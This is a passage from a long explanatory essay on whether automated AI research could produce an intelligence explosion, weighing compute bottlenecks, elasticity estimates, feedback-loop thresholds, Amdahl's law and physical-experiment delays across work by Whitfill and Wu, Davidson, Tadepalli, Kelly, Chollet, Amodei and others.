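T is the compute used in the laboratory's training runs, and x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. The estimated elasticity in this frontier version was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

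The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. The laboratories bought more and more compute per employee. In the first version, this means they were replacing costly labour with cheap compute, whereas in the frontier version they were paying more and more for experiments they could not do without.

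Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the frontier version fits the data closely, as one would expect, accounting for 98% of the variation.

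The first version's estimate is fragile too. It stayed above 1 in most of their checks but fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call this result qualitatively similar to the others, although the pace of research is capped only when the elasticity is below 1. With α at 0.5, an elasticity of 0.89 caps the pace at about 325 times its starting level, which is high enough that the cap would make little difference for a long time.

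Whitfill and Wu also work out what an explosion would require in each case. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θA<sup>φ</sup>F<sup>λ</sup>

- F is the total research effort from compute and labour combined.
- φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If it is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work.
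- θ is a constant.

If AI can fully replace human researchers and the hardware stays fixed, growth is explosive under these conditions, where γ is the weight of compute in research effort:

| Elasticity σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

When the elasticity is below 1, F has a cap, so the acceleration would have to come from A<sup>φ</sup> alone, which requires φ to be above 1. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers would have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

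An elasticity of exactly 1 removes the cap but still makes an explosion harder, because λ is multiplied by labour's weight. Suppose φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8. If compute and labour are substitutes, the sum is 1.2, which is enough for an explosion. If the elasticity is 1 and compute has two thirds of the weight, the sum is only 0.4 + 0.8/3, or about 0.67. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use similar weights and find that compute bottlenecks cut the returns to research to about a third, below the level an explosion needs.

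### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing reveal much about AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Studies of longer periods also find that labour and capital replace each other more easily. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms cannot make good use of a sudden influx of labour at first but later invent production methods that suit it. Davidson argues that automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

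He also questions whether K would stay fixed. Researchers use compute to run experiments, so if a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments on such models. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of researchers, and the argument for a cap no longer works.

The frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model contains a reply to this. A better algorithm makes both small test models and the laboratory's largest models more capable. If experiments have to keep up with the largest models, the laboratory can run no more experiments than before.

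In Forethought's note, Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute. He adds that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he says it did not.

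This is good evidence that researchers can manage with fewer frontier experiments than they once had, but it doesn't show how few they need. Total compute was also growing, recently by about 3.3 times a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so laboratories could run more small and medium-sized experiments every year. In a software explosion, any increase in the number of experiments would have to come from better algorithms.

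If automated researchers raise Whitfill and Wu's x once, from 100 to 1,000, research speeds up, but the conditions for an intelligence explosion stay the same. To escape the bottleneck, the automated researchers would have to keep raising x, which means learning as much as before from experiments that are smaller and smaller relative to the models they want to build.

Better researchers might do this, but we can learn little about them from the economic data, which cover the number of workers and not how clever they are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers about a company whose research staff were all as good as its best employee. Their median guess was that it would progress six times as fast as one whose staff were all average. The best researchers presumably choose more informative experiments and abandon hopeless ones sooner. That makes their skill more like extra compute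 than extra labour, since each experiment yields more. But good planning can save only so much, as the example of the eight compounds showed.

Davidson also mentions an objection to the formula itself, which he tentatively credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An unlimited number of AIs could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, and so carry out an experiment without any other computer. Labour could then replace compute completely, whereas the formula implies a cap even with unlimited labour. Davidson accepts that this would not be feasible in practice. It wouldn't help when hardware is fixed, because the AIs run on the same chips, and an AI that multiplies two numbers by reasoning about them uses far more computation than a chip that multiplies them directly. The objection therefore shows that the formula fails for infinite labour, but not that a real data centre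 could avoid the compute limit.

Davidson considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because AI researchers have told him they could do a lot with abundant labour, such as optimising every part of the software. He therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, though he grants that a sceptic could accept a low cap. He expects the exact value within that range to make little difference early in an explosion, but the difference appears sooner than this suggests, since a thousand times the labour gives a pace of about 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if it is 0.

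Davidson's last reply is that AI can improve by several routes, and an explosion needs only one that does not depend on experiments that use a lot of compute. One example is better scaffolding, like the kind the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote for itself.

Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) by at least 100,000 in under a year. This is a demanding definition of an explosion, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers smaller ones, using a model in which compute for experiments stays constant. It gives about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

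### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are a poor guide if the best algorithms outperform others only in large models. An improvement is scale-dependent if its advantage over earlier methods grows with compute. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements to language models have been scale-dependent. In November 2026, Forethought's podcast discussed what this means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. Its examples were the Transformer and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each piece of text.

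Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated in 2025 that pretraining algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. To show why this matters, they compare two simple formulas for a model's capability C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Under C = A × T, better algorithms always help. Under C = min(A, T) × T, an extreme case, they help only until A reaches T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves C at 100. Automated researchers could then make enormous progress on algorithms without making AI more capable, until somebody built more hardware.

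Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that researchers had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest algorithmic advances. A reader commenting on the article on LessWrong called this false, saying that researchers had first developed the three largest advances at tiny scale. The reader agreed that today's versions probably came from larger experiments, but thought that careful analysis of small ones might have been enough to find them.

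Both could be partly right. A good idea may be one of a hundred that look equally promising in a small model, and only a large experiment would show which one is worth keeping. Automated researchers would then easily generate the idea but lack the compute to identify it.

Laboratories may also have found algorithms that suit large models because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company with fast-growing compute has little reason to seek algorithms that get the most from small training runs. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would have good reason to seek them, and academic groups with little compute already do so to some extent. In Forethought's view, scale-dependence can therefore support an argument for or against a software explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

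### The strength of the feedback loop

In 2026, several researchers tried to measure the whole cycle in which better AI leads to better algorithms, which lead to better AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the strength of this cycle with a reproduction number, similar to the neutron multiplication factor k in Fermi's first nuclear reactor. Improvements amplify themselves if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below. An AI research programme could cross that threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, for instance if companies keep adding people and chips.

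Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on a similar condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is above 1:

1. **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, which makes this quantity 1.
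2. **The effect of algorithms on capability** is about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.
3. **The effect of capability on research** is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Nobody has measured it directly.

The third quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per ECI point. At that level, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort. This is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

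Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to this threshold by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers almost no help at the start of this period. Staff at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

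The true figure may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they note that labour is only part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the elasticity is 1, quadrupling it multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. But the 9% is an average, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, for example, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

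Two of the nine authors work at METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems. In a METR note, they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss possible bottlenecks in data, training compute, the compute that runs AI researchers, and experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

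The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he also draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model and estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That gap is much larger than the one between 9% and 15%, though close to the one between 3% and 15%. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but adds that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

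Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that measuring AI's contribution to research with a single number is misleading. Such a measure implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

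In his model, an explosion requires rapid growth in both the share of research tasks AI can do and the efficiency with which it does them. If AI became a million times more efficient at 90% of the tasks, people would still have to do the other 10%, and their speed would limit overall progress. If AI could do nearly every task but never needed less compute to run, the available chips would support a fixed number of AI researchers, whose progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

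Tadepalli calculates a return for efficiency and another for capability, each being the number of times that quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (He measures capability by the pace that research could reach with unlimited AI labour.) Both returns have to exceed 1. Efficiency has been growing at 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, in logarithmic units, so the return for efficiency is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The return for capability is 3.45, based largely on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time.

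Both figures are very uncertain, so he drew 200,000 random combinations of values for his six inputs from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, which means an explosion | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

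Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out compute for experiments, although he regards it as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. "Compute" in the model means only the chips that run the automated researchers, so the 49% assumes that a shortage of experiments never holds research back. His estimated return for efficiency, 1.07, is so close to 1 that a small change matters. It depends on how fast research effort grows, which he measures by counting only staff. Cunningham and colleagues also count compute for experiments, and using their growth rate of 1.10 instead of his 0.86 lowers the return to 0.84.

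Experiments take time as well as compute. In the doubling argument for a speed explosion, each cycle takes half as long as the one before, so growth reaches infinity on a particular date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this requires the time for a full cycle to approach zero rapidly. If training and testing a successor always takes at least a week, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time. It can still be faster than exponential, for example if capability doubles in the first week, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third.

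### When a bigger budget does not help

AI agents doing research may run out of good ideas before they run out of compute for experiments. METR tested this by having agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, including the cost of experiments. Spending on people kept producing improvements for longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

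The agents' curve comes from a single run, and newer models may do better. But a larger budget for experiments would probably have helped these agents little, because they seem to have lacked the judgement to choose what to try after the obvious improvements. If that is typical, present agents provide little evidence about the compute bottleneck, since they stop making progress before compute limits them. Agents with better judgement would get further, and the shortage of experiments would then matter more.

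Some AI research needs very little compute for testing. An engineer can quickly check whether a new version of a program does the same calculation faster, whereas testing a new network design may require a long training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes little compute. For example, Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found ways to reduce a language model's training time by 1%.

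But the areas where tests need little compute may be the first to run out of improvements. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, it can get at most twice as fast. Areas that don't improve also limit the gains from those that do. If a system's compute is split equally between two processes, and AI makes one a thousand times more efficient but cannot improve the other, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the new bottleneck.

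AI companies could measure how much a shortage of compute holds back their research. The most direct way would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, though Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. The same experiment would be cheaper with AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they said that twice the researchers would achieve almost nothing without more compute, that would support the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, and a million automated researchers would soon need more chips to make further progress.

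## Whether physical experiments set the pace

Some critics accept that AI may become highly intelligent but argue that the need for physical work will hold back what it can do. A million automated researchers who ran short of chips would have to wait for factories to make more. Many of the questions they might have would also require experiments outside a data centre. To find out whether a new drug damages the liver, for example, somebody has to give it to animals and patients.

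Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, criticizes what he calls "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045 and says "not much" happens the next day. He is replying to a scenario in which such an AI learns to design artificial proteins within hours, orders some by email from several laboratories, and two days later has a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones.

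Kelly expects AI to accelerate science, but not overnight. He thinks the slow parts are mostly work with living matter and large equipment. Experiments on organisms take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, he writes, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells.

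Kelly overstates his case when he implies that reading old results cannot reveal how biology works. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined. Its predictions saved biologists a great deal of work, although collecting those structures had taken about fifty years.

*The Thinkism Fallacy*, from The Technium, lists data, experience and creativity as things besides intelligence that solve problems. A superintelligence would presumably be creative, so the argument depends on data and experience.

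### Chollet and the moving bottleneck

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argues in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people. A better brain is one improved part of a large system, and the rest of the system improves slowly. In an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he adds that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck, as when a restaurant doubles its kitchen and then has too few waiters.

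His main evidence is science, which improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments. Yet he thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). He accepts that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings but denies that this shows it needs a lot. He suggests that an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. He broadly agrees that recent science has not accelerated, but blames bureaucracy and the need for every new human to learn everything from scratch.

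Chollet claims that bottlenecks prevent exponential growth. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially anyway, because people find ways around shortages. This is a good answer to Chollet's general claim but weaker evidence about speed, since an economy that grows by 3% a year takes more than two decades to double. Yudkowsky's other favourite example, a Go program that surpassed all human players after three days of self-play, involved no physical experiments.

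### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worked in biology before AI, takes a position between these two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and names five factors that would limit them.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | How intelligence might get around it |
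|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments must wait for earlier results | Test-tube methods that replace animal experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Building a larger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another can move chaotically | Tools that isolate one effect, though hardly at all for chaotic systems |
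| Constraints from humans | Trial regulations, and people's reluctance to change their habits | Better-run trials, or science that needs fewer of them |
| Physical laws | Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy | No way around |

Chaos severely limits prediction because errors grow exponentially. If a small error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a useful forecast by only ten days.

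Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the length of experiments. Some discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, which a cleverer reader of the literature might have seen sooner.

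He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A standard rule for comparing a drug with a placebo gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n ≈ 16(σ/Δ)²

- σ is the typical variation between patients.
- Δ is the average benefit of the drug.

A clinical trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to detect a benefit one tenth as large as the standard deviation in patients' outcomes, but only 64 if the benefit is half the standard deviation. Better drugs would therefore make trials much smaller, but not always shorter, because measuring five-year survival still takes five years.

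### Products, regulators and habits

Other delays begin after the research succeeds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan presents the argument he and Sayash Kapoor made in 2025. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products that use it, the first people to adopt those products, and the later changes in how people live and work. For example, language models are an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. They expect limits on speed at every stage, so they think the full effects of AI will take decades. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, lists the need to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators.

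In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss how the need for real-world experience could slow AI development itself. A travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions to learn from its failures. Its developers must wait for those failures, and customers may not want to risk having their flights booked wrongly. Narayanan thinks agents can learn to handle unusual cases, but much of this learning will have to happen inside real organisations. He says that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would count against his view. So would an agent that was reliable at shopping or planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell.

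Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety rules to keep adoption slow where mistakes are serious, as with medical devices, which the US Food and Drug Administration supervises. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a major website had just released an untested update to its chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The example shows that companies don't always wait until a system is safe, and that adoption can be fast where regulation is weak. But a chatbot on a website needs no medical licence, and companies can update one in minutes, so the example is compatible with slow adoption in hospitals.

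### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer engineering shows how much the slow parts of a project matter. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a task:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

- p is the share of the original time taken by the part that becomes faster.
- s is how many times as fast that part becomes.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and ten rounds of experiments that take two years altogether. Then p is 0.8. If thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast, eight years shrink to three days, but the experiments still take two years:

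speed-up = 1/(0.2 + 0.0008) ≈ 4.98

The project becomes about five times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would not get it past five. Most of the gain comes early, since thinking only ten times as fast already makes the project 3.6 times as fast.

Yudkowsky guessed that processors a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research at most fivefold. He guessed that researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast might speed it up fiftyfold, even in a virtual world where they could use computers but could not do new physics or biology experiments. By Amdahl's formula, a fivefold gain requires processors to account for about 80% of a project's time, and a fiftyfold gain requires thinking to account for about 98%. No fixed division of the time could produce both gains, but the guesses are compatible because fivefold is only an upper limit. Yudkowsky expected the faster researchers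 to choose smaller and quicker experiments. The formula does not account for this, because it holds only if researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions.

Critics of thinkism can therefore have the right formula but use the wrong numbers in it. Four common replies to them each change a term in the formula. In the table, thinking is always 1,000 times as fast, and each reply alone halves the time that experiments take in the ten-year project.

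| Reply | Effect on the formula | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − p stays at 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Better-designed experiments, so that five rounds are enough | The 0.2 falls to 0.1 | 9.9 |
| More experiments side by side, so that ten rounds fit into five | The 0.2 falls to 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Simulation in place of half the experiments | p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 9.9 |
| Robots that halve the time for each experiment | The 0.2 falls to 0.1 | 9.9 |
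| All four, if their effects multiply | p rises to 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 falls to 0.0125 | 75 |

The last row is optimistic. Better design and simulation might remove the same unnecessary experiments, and running experiments in parallel does not help when each depends on the result of the previous one. A single unavoidable 73-day experiment would limit the project to a 50-fold speedup.

A minimum delay limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. A thousand drug trials that take a year each can all finish in the same year if there are enough patients and clinics. This helps explain an apparent inconsistency in Amodei's essay. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both require progress to be at least a hundred times as fast. Ten years leave time for many rounds of experiments,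 each using the results of the last, while one year leaves time for only a few.

### What has happened in laboratories

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had run a protein-design campaign resembling the start of the scenario Kelly mocked. Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target as antibodies do, and a laboratory tested them. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a company blog, 354 of the 1,320 designs worked, with at least one working binder for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was between 22% and 35%, depending on the setup, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

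The laboratory tested an average of 3.7 designs for every binder it found, while typical methods would have needed about seven to ten. This supports the reply that better design reduces the number of experiments needed. Testing fewer designs may have saved little time, though, because a laboratory can test many at once and wait about as long for a hundred results as for fifty.

Suppose a tiny machine needed ten new proteins, and each design had an independent 27% chance of working. A machine built from ten untested designs would work about once in half a million attempts. If a laboratory instead tested 20 designs for each part in one batch, it would have a 98% chance of finding a working design for all ten. So one round of experiments can accomplish a lot. Real failures are not independent, however. One of Claude's 15 targets yielded no binder, despite an average of 88 designs per target.

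Most of this evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic reported the results itself, and Adaptyv Bio, a company involved in the tests, argues that AI needs automated laboratories to turn its designs into measurements. A binder is also still far from being a medicine, since it might be toxic or fail to reach its target in the body. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* that a convincing AI result still needs laboratory validation before it is a viable discovery.

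Anthropic also had Claude analyse a chemical sample. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude estimated the sample's purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%, and finished its report within 25 minutes. A chemist would have needed 30 minutes to an hour, and the laboratory's report came four days after the first measurement. If the analysis took one hour of those four days, saving 35 minutes would make the whole process less than 1% faster. The rest of the time might have been spent measuring, or waiting for somebody to write the report, a wait that AI could also shorten.

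OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more fully automated experiment in February 2026. GPT-5 designed batches of chemical mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. In six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures, far more than a person could prepare by hand, and reduced the cost of producing the protein by about 40%. These reactions take hours, but testing a treatment for ageing in mice would take much longer even with the same robots, because the mice would have to age.

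It can be hard to tell how much an AI contributed to a discovery. Suppose a company announces that its AI helped discover a new enzyme, and a research group replies that it had studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the AI. Both accounts could be true, since the AI might have helped the group see something it had missed. But anyone measuring how fast AI makes discoveries would then have to count the group's years of work as well as the AI's time.

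### Three feedback loops

Improving AI doesn't require curing diseases, so an intelligence explosion might avoid most of these delays. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI, and estimates how far each could raise effective training compute.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | What it needs from the physical world | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth |
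|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Existing chips and electricity | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies that develop chips or the machines for making them | Hardware experiments, changes to factories and a new stock of chips | Many months | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running factories | Robots, raw materials, energy and new factories | Years | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold with energy captured on Earth |

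In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms and uses them to train its successor on the chips it already has. Some improvements, such as fine-tuning, take much less than three months. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and existing factories make them. Printing a new design can begin within weeks, but by one estimate, matching the existing stock of chips would take about a year. In the chip-production loop, robots build more factories, the factories make chips for more capable AI, and that AI designs better robots.

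Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in that order. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% if the software and chip technology loops work together and 90% if all three do. These figures exclude delays from regulation or conflict, which are among the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise most.

The slowest loop, robots building more robots, is also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones if materials don't run out, and better designs add to that. By contrast, the difficulty of finding better algorithms may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

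The estimate for chip technology depends partly on how much of the research is thinking. In the past, each doubling of total spending on hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. That spending paid for laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, while AI would at first multiply only the research labour. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower return for this reason but think it will probably still be above one doubling. They also point out that hardware research is hard to automate because checking the results requires physical experiments.

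The authors describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible:

- **Gradual:** software and chip technology are not enough for acceleration, so AI progress speeds up only as robots build more factories.
- **Bumpy:** software improves effective compute about a thousandfold within a short time and then slows down, and further acceleration has to wait for hardware.
- **Rapid:** software improves it at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster.

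The rapid scenario is the strongest reply to Kelly because AI first becomes much more intelligent without waiting for physical experiments, then uses its intelligence to shorten them. The scenario requires the software loop to keep going on a fixed stock of chips, and sceptics about compute doubt that it can. Even so, Davidson and colleagues consider a jump from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training takes months and compute is limited.

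Some researchers think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so. A fruit fly population with enough food can double in about a day, so physical things, including brains, can multiply this fast. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and general-purpose chips might take longer to make.

### Becoming more intelligent and achieving more

Kelly and Amodei both describe limits on what AI can achieve, but neither denies that it may become far more intelligent than people. Kelly imagines superintelligence arriving without immortality. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably help create more powerful AI and keep getting smarter quickly, while other factors limit what it accomplishes. Their arguments therefore do not challenge Chalmers's premises. An AI could far surpass people at mathematics and algorithm design and still have to wait ten years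 to learn whether a drug prevents dementia.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around Amodei's bottlenecks. Amodei largely agrees, since he expects intelligence to find ways around most of them over time. They disagree about how long that will take and whether much smarter AI would achieve much more than Amodei predicts.

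External limits can also slow the growth of intelligence itself when further progress requires new chips, or when AI can learn a skill only by using it in the world and seeing the consequences. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that research and real-world use advance together. If they are right that AI needs feedback from real-world use, slow adoption will delay later generations of AI as well as the benefits of the present one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, however, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems and would still apply if AI could improve itself.

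A limit on what AI can achieve may also matter less for dangerous uses than for helpful ones. Cotra accepts that regulation and cautious employers could delay the automation of the last jobs for a long time, but she is more concerned about where the first explosive consequences will appear. People who use AI illegally do not wait for regulatory approval. Persuasion, fraud and cyberattacks also do not require cell cultures or new factories, so the delays Kelly describes would do little to slow them.
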